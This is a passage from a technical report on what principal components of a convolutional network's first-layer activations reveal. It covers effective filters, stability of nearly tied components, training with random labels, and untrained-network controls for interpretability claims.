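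Belsten and colleagues also treated each pixel separately, so their result doesn't show how colour varies across a patch. If the correlations between positions were the same for every colour axis, each patch component would be a wave in one colour contrast, and its variance would be proportional to the wave's variance times the colour axis's variance. The uniform blue–orange component would then rank among the broader black-and-white waves, as it does in the ImageNet crops. This assumption fails for Places365, where blue–orange is correlated with four of the 15 leading components, often mixed with vertical bands. *The Principal Components of Natural Images Revisited* (Heidemann, 2006) gives a way to measure how much such joint variation in space and colour contributes to the total at selected frequencies.

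A network also doesn't necessarily rely heavily on a colour because it has high variance. Alsallakh and colleagues predicted that losing blue would harm ImageNet classifiers more than losing green, because blue–orange explains more variance than green–violet. They replaced one colour value at every pixel with the average of the other two and tested ResNet-18, which normally classifies 69.7% of the images correctly. Accuracy fell to 60.6% without blue and 62.1% without green, as predicted, but it fell furthest, to 56.5%, without red. They attribute this to red contributing to both orange and violet. Blue also contributes to both contrasts, so variance alone doesn't explain why red matters so much more.

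### Sparse coding finds different colour axes

PCA uses only variances and covariances, so it cannot distinguish between directions after whitening. If the scores followed a normal distribution, the whitened data would have no further structure. But most pixels in natural images are close to grey, and strongly saturated colours occur more often than a normal distribution with the same variance would predict.

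Belsten and colleagues measured this with excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution and positive when extreme values are unusually common. It was −0.6 for the achromatic axis, 4.3 for S against L + M, and 27.0 for L against M. L against M, the component with the least variance, has by far the heaviest tails. Each colour axis also has more extreme values towards one end than the other.

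To describe this structure, they used *sparse coding*, which represents each colour as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a learned set. The vectors are learned so that these sums reproduce the data accurately while the total of the weights stays small. They also required every weight to be zero or positive. With six vectors, the method produced red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. People tend to perceive the first four as unmixed hues.

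Unlike principal components, the sparse-coding vectors extend in only one direction, so red and green have separate vectors, which need not lie on a single line through the mean. Of the four hue vectors, all but red tend to lie between PCA's colour axes rather than along them. Red and green still act as opposites, as do blue and yellow, because the method almost never uses both members of a pair to represent the same colour.

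Belsten and colleagues chose to use six vectors. With five, the model had no separate green, and with eight it added a violet. They compared the six learned vectors with a set aligned to PCA's axes and a set based on teal, lime, orange and purple. The learned set reproduced the data more accurately with smaller coefficients. This is good evidence that it fits the distribution of natural colours better by the standard of sparse coding, but PCA's axes are still the directions of greatest variance. Because the same pixels support both descriptions, a colour component found by PCA is not necessarily a basic colour of the scene or of human vision.

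### The tiger drawing

Mairal and colleagues repeated their analysis on every overlapping patch of a single hand-drawn picture of a tiger. They again got sine waves, much like those from 400,000 natural patches. They conclude that the wave patterns are "unrelated to the underlying structure of natural images".

This result follows from how the patches were cut. If the sample includes every possible patch of a picture, each pixel position in the patch passes over almost the whole picture. The statistics are then nearly the same at every position, whatever the picture shows, and the derivation above applies. The drawing does resemble photographs in that its nearby pixels are correlated. In a picture of uncorrelated noise, all the variances would be equal and PCA would not favor waves. So the experiment shows that waves do not require photographic content, though they do require some correlation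 between positions.

Patch components contain some information about photographs. The colour axes, the balance between horizontal and vertical patterns, and how quickly the variance falls with frequency all depend on the pictures. However, the shape of a striped component is weak evidence of anything, because almost any picture with correlated pixels would have produced it.

### Wave-like artefacts in other fields

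Konstantin (2012) shows in a blog post that random shifts are enough to produce such waves. He joined 50 random steps, each five entries long, into one jagged vector and made 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount with the end wrapped round to the beginning. PCA on the copies gives sine and cosine components, though the original vector contains no regular wave. Because the shifts wrap round, the entries form a ring, as in the four-pixel example.

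Even small shifts can create extra components. The appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* imagines a group of neurons that all follow one bell-shaped signal z(t) at different strengths. If researchers record them together, PCA finds a single component. If they pool recordings from separate sessions, the response of neuron i may be shifted by a small time τ, and is then approximately

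a z(t) + a τ z′(t),

where a is the neuron's strength and z′ is the slope of the signal. The slope of a bell curve rises above zero and then falls below it, so a second, wave-like component appears, although the neurons still encode only one signal. Something similar happens when someone cuts the same edge at slightly different positions in a set of patches.

Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) treats the problem more generally. In their commentary on it, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording explain that oscillating components arise from data that are merely smooth in time or space, or that consist of shifted copies of a signal. They note that researchers had long known this about images. To illustrate how little the components reveal about the data, they show that a normally distributed cloud of points, a mixture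 of several clouds and the outline of a dinosaur can all have the same principal components.

In population genetics, misreading such patterns affected accounts of human history. *Simulation of Molecular Data under Diverse Evolutionary Scenarios* recounts how Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues interpreted gradients in component maps of Europe as traces of ancient migrations. In 2008, Novembre and Stephens showed that similar gradients can arise without such migrations if genetic similarity simply declines with distance. In later simulations by François and colleagues of farmers spreading across Europe, the gradient often ran at right angles to the direction of expansion. The migrations may well have happened, but the maps were poor evidence for them. *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation in Population* (Frichot, Schoville and colleagues, 2012) addressed the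 problem by including the expected decline with distance in the statistical model, so that PCA would describe the remaining structure.

A researcher can apply the same reasoning by generating random noise images with the same pixel covariances as a set of photographs. These images contain no objects or true edges, but their patches have the same principal components as patches from the photographs. The activations of any first layer also have the same principal components for both sets of images before the ReLU, because the layer is linear up to that point.

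## Theory: how patch statistics and filters determine the components

Before the ReLU, the components of a first layer's activations depend only on the layer's filters and the covariance of the pixels. With a little algebra, we can derive exactly what each component measures, and also when a network's components must look like those of the photographs.

### The covariance of the activations

Subtracting the mean activation vector cancels the biases and leaves a − μ = W(p − p̄), where p̄ is the average patch.

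From here on, C is the covariance matrix of the pixel patches, with 363 rows and columns at AlexNet's filter size. S is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, which the opening section called C. Each is the average, over the sample, of a centred vector times its own transpose. W is the same for every patch and so comes outside the average:

S = average of W(p − p̄)(p − p̄)ᵀWᵀ = WCWᵀ.

### The effective filter

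The score of a patch on an activation component v is

v · (a − μ) = v · W(p − p̄) = (Wᵀv) · (p − p̄).

The vector f = Wᵀv is the component's *effective filter*. It is the pixel-by-pixel sum of the layer's filters, each multiplied by its channel's weight in v. For AlexNet, f contains 363 numbers and can be displayed as an 11 × 11 colour image. In the two-channel layer, the effective filter of component 1 is uniform, and that of component 2 is positive on the left and negative on the right.

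Dey and colleagues write that a layer's equation would be its most complete explanation, but would be hard for people to interpret. The first layer is an exception because the equation for a component's score can be shown as a picture. That picture determines the exact score of every possible patch, so it is fair to ask what a row of nearest patches adds.

The effective filter shows which pixels change the score. The patches show what photographs with that score look like, which can include patterns in pixels that don't affect the score. Suppose a patch has two pixels, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between them, and the layer has a single filter, (1, 0), which uses only the left pixel. When the left pixel is one unit lighter than average, the right pixel is on average 0.9 units lighter. Both pixels would therefore go from dark to light across a patch row, and a viewer would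 call the component brightness, although changing the right pixel does not change the score.

In general, the best linear estimate of the patch behind a target point μ + tv is

p̄ + (t/κ)Cf,

where κ is the variance of the component. The estimate has the shape of Cf rather than f. The two shapes match only if f is an eigenvector of C, in which case the effective filter is itself a patch component.

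Nearest patches can also be found where there is no effective filter. After a ReLU, and so in every deeper layer, no single pixel pattern determines the score. The first layer is therefore the only place where patch rows can be checked against an exact effective filter.

### When activation components match patch components

Suppose that WᵀW and C have the same eigenvectors. For a pixel pattern u of length 1, the number

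g = uᵀWᵀWu = ‖Wu‖²

is the layer's *squared gain* for that pattern: the sum of the squares of all the channels' responses to it, leaving out the biases. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, average over the filters instead of adding, and call the resulting list of gains, one for each patch component, the energy profile.

Let u be a patch component with variance λ, so that Cu = λu. By assumption, it is also an eigenvector of WᵀW, so WᵀWu = gu. Multiplying Wu by S gives

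S(Wu) = WCWᵀWu = WC(gu) = gλ(Wu).

Wu is therefore an eigenvector of S, with eigenvalue gλ. Its length is √g, so if g is above zero, the activation component is v = Wu/√g and its effective filter is

Wᵀv = WᵀWu/√g = √g u.

The effective filter is therefore proportional to the patch component, and the activation variance is the patch variance times the squared gain. Perpendicular patch components give perpendicular activation components, because Wu · Wu′ = g′(u · u′) = 0. Together, the activation components account for all the variance in the layer. Patch components with zero gain produce no activation component.

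In this case, adding (t/√g)u to the average patch produces the target point μ + tv exactly, so a program can draw the ideal patch row without searching for patches. For large t, though, some pixel values may fall outside the permitted range.

The condition applies to the filters as a group, so individual filters don't have to resemble patch components. Multiplying W by any rotation Q changes the filters but not WᵀW, since (QW)ᵀQW = WᵀW. The effective filters don't change either, so two layers with very different filters can have identical effective filters. This may explain how Gabor filters, which fade towards the edges, could combine into waves that fill the patch. If a layer has similar Gabor filters centred at many positions, WᵀW depends little on position, and its eigenvectors are approximately waves for the same reason that those of C are.

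If AlexNet's filters meet the condition, its effective filters should look like the patch components that Alsallakh and colleagues printed at the same size. If they do not, multiplying Sv = κv by Wᵀ still gives

(WᵀW)Cf = κf,

so the effective filter is an eigenvector of the product of the two matrices and depends on both. The one-filter layer above is an example. The eigenvectors of C are the sum and difference of the two pixels, those of WᵀW are the separate pixels, and the effective filter matches no patch component. Only measurement can settle how closely a trained layer meets the condition.

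### Random filters

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, call one matrix *aligned* with another if each eigenspace of the second lies within an eigenspace of the first. An eigenspace is the set of all eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue, together with the zero vector. The identity matrix is aligned with every symmetric matrix, because every nonzero vector is an eigenvector of the identity with eigenvalue 1. If WᵀW is a multiple of the identity, the squared gain is the same for every pattern, so the activation components match the patch components and have the same shares of variance for any collection of photographs.

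Filters with independent random weights of equal variance meet this condition on average, and Chowers and Weiss find that the energy profile of such filters is roughly flat. An untrained layer should therefore also show brightness, waves and colour contrasts.

But the match is only approximate. With 96 random filters, the squared gain for a given pattern typically varies by about 14% from one set of filters to another. More seriously, 96 filters span only 96 of the 363 dimensions of an AlexNet patch. On average they capture 26% of the squared length of any fixed pattern, which limits the cosine between an effective filter and uniform brightness to about 0.51. Drawn as an image, the effective filter would look like a faint uniform patch under heavy noise.

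The nearest patches would run cleanly from dark to light even though the effective filter looked mostly like noise, because photographs vary little in the direction of that noise. If brightness accounts for 80% of the patch variance, the noise contributes only about 0.3% of the variance of the leading score. Many later networks use filters of 3 by 3 pixels and 3 colours, which have only 27 weights. With 64 random filters of that size, the typical cosine rises to about 0.84, and the drawing of the effective filter should be recognisable.

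### An invented example

Suppose photographs have four patch components and a layer's filters meet the condition exactly. The filters respond weakly to uniform brightness and strongly to colour.

| Patch component | Patch variance | Share of patch variance | Squared gain | Activation variance | Share of activation variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 100 | 80.6% | 0.06 | 6 | 34.1% |
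| Cosine stripes | 10 | 8.1% | 0.4 | 4 | 22.7% |
| Sine stripes | 10 | 8.1% | 0.4 | 4 | 22.7% |
| Blue against yellow | 4 | 3.2% | 0.9 | 3.6 | 20.5% |

The patterns and their order are the same in the photographs and the layer, but their shares of variance are very different. An untrained layer with equal gains would keep brightness at about 81%. In this layer, the low gain for brightness cuts its share to 34%, and the high gain for colour raises blue–yellow from 3% to 20%. The order could also change if the squared gain for blue–yellow were above 1.5, because its activation variance would then exceed 6 and it would come first.

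So even when the shapes of the components come entirely from the photographs, their variances contain information about the filters. Each activation variance reflects both the photographs and the filters, so an analyst has to divide it by the corresponding patch variance to isolate the filters' effect.

If the squared gains were 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.25, each the reciprocal of the corresponding patch variance, all four activation variances would equal 1. The layer would then whiten these four patterns completely. Every direction in the space they span would be an eigenvector of S, and PCA on a sample would return four arbitrary orthogonal directions in that space.

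Suppose it returned a component that mixed the brightness and blue–yellow directions equally. Its effective filter would be 0.07 times the brightness pattern plus 0.35 times the blue–yellow pattern, so it would look mostly blue and yellow when drawn. But the estimated patch at a score of 1 would differ from the average by 7.07 times the brightness pattern plus 1.41 times the blue–yellow pattern, because brightness varies much more in the photographs. The row of patches would therefore go mostly from dark to light. Someone who saw only the filter could name the component differently from someone who saw only the patches, and neither name would describe it fully.

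### Why near-ties are unstable

Exact whitening is an extreme case, but two nearly equal variances cause a milder form of the same problem. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, bound the angle θ between the true component and its estimate from a sample:

sin θ ≤ 2‖Ŝ − S‖ / gap.

Here Ŝ is the sample covariance matrix, ‖Ŝ − S‖ is the most that the error matrix Ŝ − S can stretch a unit vector, and the gap is the distance from the component's variance to the nearest variance of another component.

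Suppose the error in the example is 0.02. The gap for brightness is 6 − 4 = 2, so its component can turn by at most 1.1 degrees. The gap for blue–yellow is 0.4, which allows 5.7 degrees. The sine and cosine have no gap between them, so the theorem gives no bound for either one. It does bound the plane they span, because the gap that matters for the plane is the one between the pair and the nearest other eigenvalue. The plane can tilt by at most about 8 degrees, however far the two components turn within it.

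The bound covers the least favourable error of a given size. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, refine it by taking into account how the error interacts with the eigenvectors. For normally distributed data, Maennel and colleagues give a more direct estimate. With n independent samples, two components with variances λ₁ and λ₂ rotate into each other by an angle whose standard deviation is about

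√(λ₁λ₂/n) / |λ₁ − λ₂| radians.

This depends only on the ratio of the two variances and the sample size. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, also conclude that the error depends on this ratio. Empirical orthogonal functions are climate science's name for principal components. For variances of 4 and 3.6, the formula gives 17 degrees with a thousand patches and about half a degree with a million.

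Sampling error should therefore matter little when researchers take one activation vector from each of a million photographs. It would rotate two components by 10 degrees only if their variances were within about 0.6% of each other. Taking many patches from each image reduces sampling error less than taking the same number from separate images. Maennel and colleagues compared components from two halves of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using about 27 million patches from each half. The leading component rotated by 0.05 degrees. The ninth and tenth, with variances of 0.128 and 0.126, each rotated by about 8 degrees, though the formula for independent patches predicts only one or two degrees. The rotation is probably larger than predicted because patches from the same image overlap and share its lighting.

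In a comparison of filters from two groups of 30 trained networks, the fifth component of one group's filter weights was mainly a mixture of the other group's fifth and sixth components, with weights of 0.86 and −0.36. Those two components had nearly equal variances, 0.107 and 0.104, and the plane they span was relatively stable.

Differences between photograph collections or between training runs may well be larger than the sampling error, and a larger sample cannot remove them. The theorem covers these differences too, since Ŝ can be any other covariance matrix. In oceanography, Gille's *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions* advises treating neighbouring components with nearly equal variance as a coupled pair instead of interpreting each one. For a first layer, this means comparing the planes spanned by such pairs across networks before comparing single components.

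### Polarity and phase

The tied stripes in the example also show why it takes two components to represent phase. Let x be the score on the cosine component and y the score on the sine component. The table compares two ways to get from (2, 0) to (−2, 0).

| Step | Straight line (x, y) | Stripes | Circle (x, y) | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0) | Full contrast | (2, 0) | Full contrast |
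| 2 | (1, 0) | Half contrast | (1.41, 1.41) | Full contrast, shifted by 1/8 cycle |
| 3 | (0, 0) | None | (0, 2) | Full contrast, shifted by 1/4 cycle |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | Half contrast, reversed | (−1.41, 1.41) | Full contrast, shifted by 3/8 cycle |
| 5 | (−2, 0) | Full contrast, reversed | (−2, 0) | Full contrast, shifted by 1/2 cycle |

Both routes begin and end with the same pictures, so someone who saw only the ends could not distinguish them.

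A patch row for one component always follows a straight line through activation space, so it can show polarity but not a smooth change of phase. In 2020, Dey and colleagues described phase as controlling a filter's "dark/light edge orientation", which this report calls polarity. Their labelled example came from independent component analysis (ICA), a relative of PCA designed to produce statistically independent scores, but the same limit applies to any straight line through that space.

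Testing for phase in the full sense takes a second component with the same stripes a quarter-cycle away. An analyst could place the targets on a circle,

μ + r(cos θ v₁ + sin θ v₂),

where v₁ and v₂ are the two components, and check whether the stripes in the nearest patches slide as θ increases. If the layer's gains for the two patterns differ, the path of a sliding pattern is an ellipse.

Real patches have borders, which give the two components in a pair different variances, so they may not be next to each other in the list.

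### Centring, channel scale and the nonlinearity

Some software runs PCA without subtracting the mean. It then finds the eigenvectors of S + μμᵀ instead of S, and the leading direction shifts towards the mean. For example, adding a bias of 5 to channel R in the two-channel layer changes the mean to (5, 10), and the leading uncentred direction is 0.46L + 0.89R. The bias is unrelated to the photographs, and with centring the leading direction remains an equal sum of L and R.

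Chowers and Weiss define their patch components without centring and assume in their proofs that the average patch is zero. For pixels, centring probably affects the components' shapes less. The average of patches from random positions is almost uniform, so leaving the mean in mostly enlarges a component that is already close to uniform.

Each channel's scale affects the activation components, even with centring. Doubling one channel's weights and bias doubles its output after the ReLU. If no normalisation step comes between the two layers, halving the next layer's weights for that channel restores the original network function. The activation components still change, because WᵀW changes. Two networks that give the same output for every image can therefore have different activation components.

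Dividing each channel by its standard deviation removes this ambiguity. In the two-channel layer with R doubled, the components are again the equally weighted sum and difference of the channels, with 90% and 10% of the variance. But a channel that hardly responds to anything then counts as much as a strong one. Rescaling can also change whether a layer meets the shared-eigenvector condition.

Running PCA after the ReLU can add components that are absent before it. Suppose two channels have opposite edge filters and no bias, so their outputs before the ReLU are x and −x. All the variance then lies along their difference, which measures polarity. After the ReLU, one channel outputs the positive part of x and the other outputs the size of the negative part. Their difference is still x, but their sum is now |x|, the strength of the edge regardless of polarity. If x follows a normal distribution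 with mean zero, this new component has 27% of the variance. It runs from flat patches to strong edges of either polarity, so its ends are not negatives of each other.

The 2020 results probably use activations taken after the ReLU, because Dey and colleagues also applied non-negative matrix factorisation to the activations, which requires non-negative input. The rule that opposite ends of a component show negative images of each other therefore need not hold for those results.

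After the ReLU, the pixel covariance no longer determines the components. Filter responses to photographs usually have heavier tails than a normal distribution. If x follows a Laplace distribution, which has such tails, with the same variance, the share of the edge-strength component rises from 27% to 33%. Photographs and random noise with identical pixel covariances can therefore have different components after the ReLU.

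## Training experiments: random labels, frozen filters and untrained networks

Training changes a layer's gains, which affect how much variance each activation component explains. A layer might respond weakly to brightness, for instance, because lighting is a poor guide to what a photograph shows. Chowers and Weiss tested such task-based explanations by training networks on random labels and by freezing the first layer. They found that the gains depend far more on the statistics of the photographs and on how gradient descent works than on the classification task.

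### Energy profiles

To compare first layers, Chowers and Weiss take the patch components u₁, u₂, … of the training images and calculate, for each one,

eᵢ² = (1/K) Σₖ (wₖ · uᵢ)²,

where w₁ to w_K are the layer's K filters. The list of values eᵢ is the *energy profile*. Each eᵢ² is the squared gain for the pattern uᵢ divided by the number of filters, so layers of different widths are comparable. Chowers and Weiss count two layers as similar if their profiles correlate highly. Reordering, rotating or uniformly rescaling a layer's filters does not affect this correlation.

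They trained VGG-11 and ResNet-18, two common convolutional networks, on small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on faces (CelebA). The correlations between profiles were:

| Profiles compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 with different random seeds | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| VGG-11 with different first-layer widths | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| VGG-11 and ResNet-18 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
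| VGG-11 before and after training | −0.13 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| VGG-11 with true and with random labels | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The trained layers respond most to patterns of intermediate spatial frequency and least to the broadest and finest ones. Before training, they respond almost equally to all of them. This difference is better evidence of learning than the near-zero correlations in the fourth row, because the small variations in a nearly flat response profile are mostly chance and would correlate weakly with almost anything.

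### Random labels and frozen filters

A network trained on random labels still develops the peaked frequency profile, which correlates at 0.90 to 0.96 with the profile from true labels. Each training image is assigned a random class, so the network can only memorise the labels. If the peaked profile were an adaptation to object recognition, it should disappear under this training. Insensitivity to very low and very high frequencies would make sense for recognising objects, since low frequencies often reflect lighting and high ones are often noise, but the profile develops without that task.

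In a second test, Chowers and Weiss gave VGG networks random first-layer filters and trained only the later layers on CIFAR-10. In the deeper networks, accuracy and loss were almost the same as with full training, on both training and validation images, so later layers can apparently compensate for random filters. The gap was larger in the shallower networks.

The layer sizes make this less surprising. VGG's first layer has 64 filters with 27 weights each, so even random filters almost certainly preserve all the information in a patch before the ReLU. The second layer can then reweight that information. In AlexNet, frozen random filters would discard most pixel patterns, so the same experiment might well hurt its performance more.

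*Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025) reports that networks with fixed random spatial filters do only slightly worse than fully trained ones, as long as they can learn to mix channels. The filters still need variety, though much of it can be random. Accuracy fell sharply when every input channel received the same nine random filters, and collapsed when the filters passed each pixel on unchanged.

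### A formula for linear networks

To explain why different labels give the same profile, Chowers and Weiss analysed a much simpler network. It has one convolutional layer and no ReLU, and it averages its outputs over the image to predict a number. The prediction depends only on the image's average patch and the layer's average filter, so each step of gradient descent changes every filter by the same amount.

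Let zᵢ be the average filter's weight on patch component uᵢ. With squared error, and leaving out constants, each step changes it by

η(bᵢ − λᵢ²zᵢ),

where η is the step size, λᵢ² is the variance of the patch component and bᵢ is its covariance with the labels. Starting from zero, the weight after t steps is

zᵢ = bᵢ(1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ)/λᵢ².

If the labels have nothing to do with the component, bᵢ would be zero in an infinite dataset. In a finite one, some correlation arises by chance, and its typical size is proportional to λᵢ. Substituting this gives the energy profile:

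eᵢ ∝ (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ)/λᵢ.

The labels have dropped out. Only the patch variances, the step size and the number of steps remain.

Early in training, eᵢ is roughly proportional to λᵢ, so the layer responds most to brightness. As training continues, each eᵢ levels off at a multiple of 1/λᵢ, and high-variance components level off first. In between, the profile peaks where λᵢ² is about 1.26/(ηt), and it peaks at finer patterns as t grows. The table shows this for three invented variances and a step size of 0.001.

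| Patch component | Patch variance | eᵢ after 10 steps | After 100 | After 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 100 | 0.065 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Broad stripes | 10 | 0.030 | 0.200 | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| Fine stripes | 1 | 0.010 | 0.095 | 0.632 | 1.000 |

The derivation assumes small initial filters with zero mean, a very large number of patches, labels uncorrelated with each patch component, and no correlation between different patches of the same image. Chowers and Weiss checked the assumption about labels on CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes and found correlations near zero. The assumption that patches are uncorrelated is false for photographs, where nearby patches share lighting and surfaces.

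The formula nevertheless fits real networks well. Its correlation with trained profiles averages 0.90 for five ImageNet models, 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.96 for CelebA, compared with about 0.1 for random initial filters. Chowers and Weiss chose the number of steps t that fitted each network best, so the formula predicts a family of possible profiles, but t is the only number adjusted to fit each one. The ImageNet profiles they print are for filters 3 or 7 pixels wide, so applying the result to AlexNet's 11-pixel filters is an extrapolation.

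### Partial whitening

Gains proportional to 1/λᵢ would whiten the patches completely. Because training stops after a finite number of steps, the formula predicts that a network will fully whiten only the high-variance patterns.

Chowers and Weiss measured how strongly a layer's outputs at one position correlate with its outputs at another. At a distance of 10 pixels, the correlation is above 0.5 for the raw red, green and blue values, and almost the same for random filters. Trained filters reduce it to about 0.2, while perfect whitening would reduce it to zero. The training objective did not explicitly reward removing these correlations.

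### Changing the labels or the photographs

Two further experiments changed the supposed causes directly. In the first, Chowers and Weiss sorted the CIFAR-10 images by how much energy their patches had in one component and divided them into ten equal classes, so a network trained on these classes had to detect that component. When they used the fifteenth component, the correlation between this network's profile and the random-label profile fell to about zero. The effect was larger for components that networks trained on random labels hardly learn.

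In the second experiment, Chowers and Weiss kept the true labels and multiplied one component of every patch by a constant, which raised that component's variance. With the new variance, the formula still matched the trained networks.

A first layer can therefore adapt to a task that depends on a single patch component. Ordinary object labels have little effect on the energy profile because a few neighbouring pixels contain little information about what a photograph shows.

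### Filters that share eigenvectors with the patches

The energy profile measures how strongly a layer responds to each patch component, but not whether the layer's activation components match the patch components, so the shared-eigenvector condition needs separate evidence. In the linear network, the two sets of components generally do not match, because every filter learns the same pattern and what the layer has learned therefore varies along only one direction in activation space.

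Maennel and colleagues proved that when networks are trained on random labels, the covariance matrix of their filters has, on average, the patches' principal components as eigenvectors. This holds for any architecture or learning rate, provided the patches follow a normal distribution with mean zero and the initial weights favour no direction. The proof relies on symmetry. Reversing the sign of every patch's score on one component gives an equally likely dataset, and training on it from mirrored initial weights produces mirrored filters. A filter and its mirror image are therefore equally likely. Mirroring changes the sign of the product of a filter's weights on that component and on any other, so the average product must be zero, which makes the components eigenvectors of the covariance matrix.

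Photographs are not normally distributed, and any one network has a limited number of filters, so the match can only be approximate. Maennel and colleagues measured it with a misalignment score that is zero when the eigenvectors match perfectly. In a small network with 256 filters, trained on CIFAR-10, the score stayed far below that of a random set of axes. This held throughout training, with both random and true labels. They also pooled the filters of 70 networks trained on random labels. The leading eigenvectors looked like patch components or mixtures of two of them, although this was not obvious from the individual filters.

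As a patch component's variance increased, the variance of the filters along it first rose and then fell, again with both kinds of label. Maennel and colleagues suggested that high-variance components learn faster, but that gradient descent limits the very largest ones because they would otherwise dominate the rest. The later formula also rises and then falls.

Combining the two results shows what training should do to the activation components. If the eigenvectors match, the variance of each activation component is proportional to eᵢ²λᵢ², which under the formula equals

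(1 − (1 − ηλᵢ²)ᵗ)².

For small steps, this always increases with λᵢ, so training can make the variances more equal but cannot change their order. In the example above, brightness has 90% of the patch variance. Ignoring the initial weights, it has 98% of the activation variance after 10 steps, 71% after 100 and 42% after 1,000. By then, broad stripes also have almost exactly 42%, so PCA could return mixtures of the two. The leading components of a well-trained layer may therefore be less clearly separated than those of an untrained one.

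Maennel and colleagues also found that this covariance accounts for most of what the first layer gains from training on random labels. A small network pre-trained on random labels learned a later task faster. It kept almost all of this advantage when they replaced its learned filters with random ones drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance.

### Where the task leaves its mark

Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the Universality of Neural Encodings in CNNs*, trained VGG networks and computed the principal components of the spatial filters in each layer. From the second layer onwards, roughly the same components appeared with filters 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and with random labels. Neighbouring components sometimes swapped order when their eigenvalues were close. The first layer had a different set, so this is only indirect evidence about first-layer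 components.

The task did affect how the layers combine channels. Guth and Ménard fixed the spatial filters, trained only the channel weights, and measured the similarity of the weight covariances on a scale where 0 is the level expected from randomly rotated weights. The similarity between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random labels was only about 0.2. Two networks trained on different random labellings remained similar up to about the fifth layer. Random labels therefore produce a consistent solution, but its channel weights differ from those learned for real objects.

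Principal components can be useful even if training on the task did not create them. In *Rapid unsupervised alignment with the natural image manifold*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2025) built a network with fixed wavelet filters (small wave patterns of several sizes) and set its channel weights without labels. Each layer projected its input onto the leading principal components of its own activations for 100,000 ImageNet photographs. Up to its intermediate layers, this network predicted human brain responses to pictures as well as a conventionally trained one, and much better than one with random channel weights. It also learned a later classification task faster, and freezing the first half of its layers reduced accuracy only slightly.

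A brightness or phase component in a trained network need not reflect the task, because the pattern comes from the photographs and gradient descent adjusts its gain in much the same way for true and random labels. The component's presence and share of the variance are not enough to show that the network learned it in order to recognise objects.

A trained network can still depend on its first layer. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, trained networks normally and then reset one layer at a time to its initial random weights, without retraining the others. In VGG networks on CIFAR-10, resetting layers near the input greatly reduced accuracy, while resetting many of the later layers had little effect. This is compatible with the frozen-filter experiment, because the later layers there could adjust to the random filters throughout training, whereas here they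 had adjusted to learned filters that were then replaced.

We cannot tell from this result whether later layers use the brightness component. Rotating the first layer's outputs would also scramble the second layer's input, but every activation component would keep the same effective filter. Changing the channels can therefore make accuracy collapse even when the leading components stay the same.

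### The untrained-network control

A simple way to check any interpretation is to repeat the whole procedure, from the same photographs through to the choice of labels, on the same architecture with random weights. Anything that appears in both the trained and untrained networks does not require training.

Patch rows are a poor way to tell a trained first layer from an untrained one, because random filters also give rows that run from dark to light. The variance shares and effective filters are more informative. For instance, if brightness has a smaller share of the variance in the trained layer, the drop comes from training. A network trained on random labels is a useful second control. It is trained on the same photographs with the same algorithm but has no meaningful task, so differences between it and the normally trained network show the effects of the task.

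*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such comparisons routine. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper reports a similar artefact in BERT, a language model, with completely random weights. When 300 film-review sentences are run through it, some principal components of the activations correlate with whether the review is positive, at the usual 5% significance level. With so many components, some will pass by chance, and a standard correction for multiple tests would remove these. Searching many components for expected visual features carries the same risk of chance matches.

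The paper lists other controls, including partly trained networks, resetting a single block of layers, and random rotations of the activations. Not all of them suit a first layer. Resetting later blocks cannot affect first-layer activations, and a random rotation before the ReLU would leave the patch rows unchanged.

Several recent studies apply the same idea to *sparse autoencoders*, small networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and from versions of those models with random weights. Another language model described each direction based on text that activated it, then tried to use the description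 to identify other text that did so. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

The trained and random models did differ when Heap and colleagues measured how widely each direction's activity spread over different tokens (words or parts of words). The spread grew in later layers of the trained model but stayed low in the random ones, because many of their directions responded to only one or a few tokens. Heap and colleagues stress that they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. The descriptions could be accurate in both cases, but they described simpler things in the random networks. A brightness label for an untrained first layer can likewise be accurate without describing anything the network learned.

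Other controls randomise the interpretability method instead of the network. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed parts of the autoencoders at or near random values and applied them to trained language models. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.69 on a test of whether single directions match known concepts, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders. For image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. Scores based on matching directions to annotated concepts were clearly lower in both controls, but some other measures hardly changed, and the untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on one measure.

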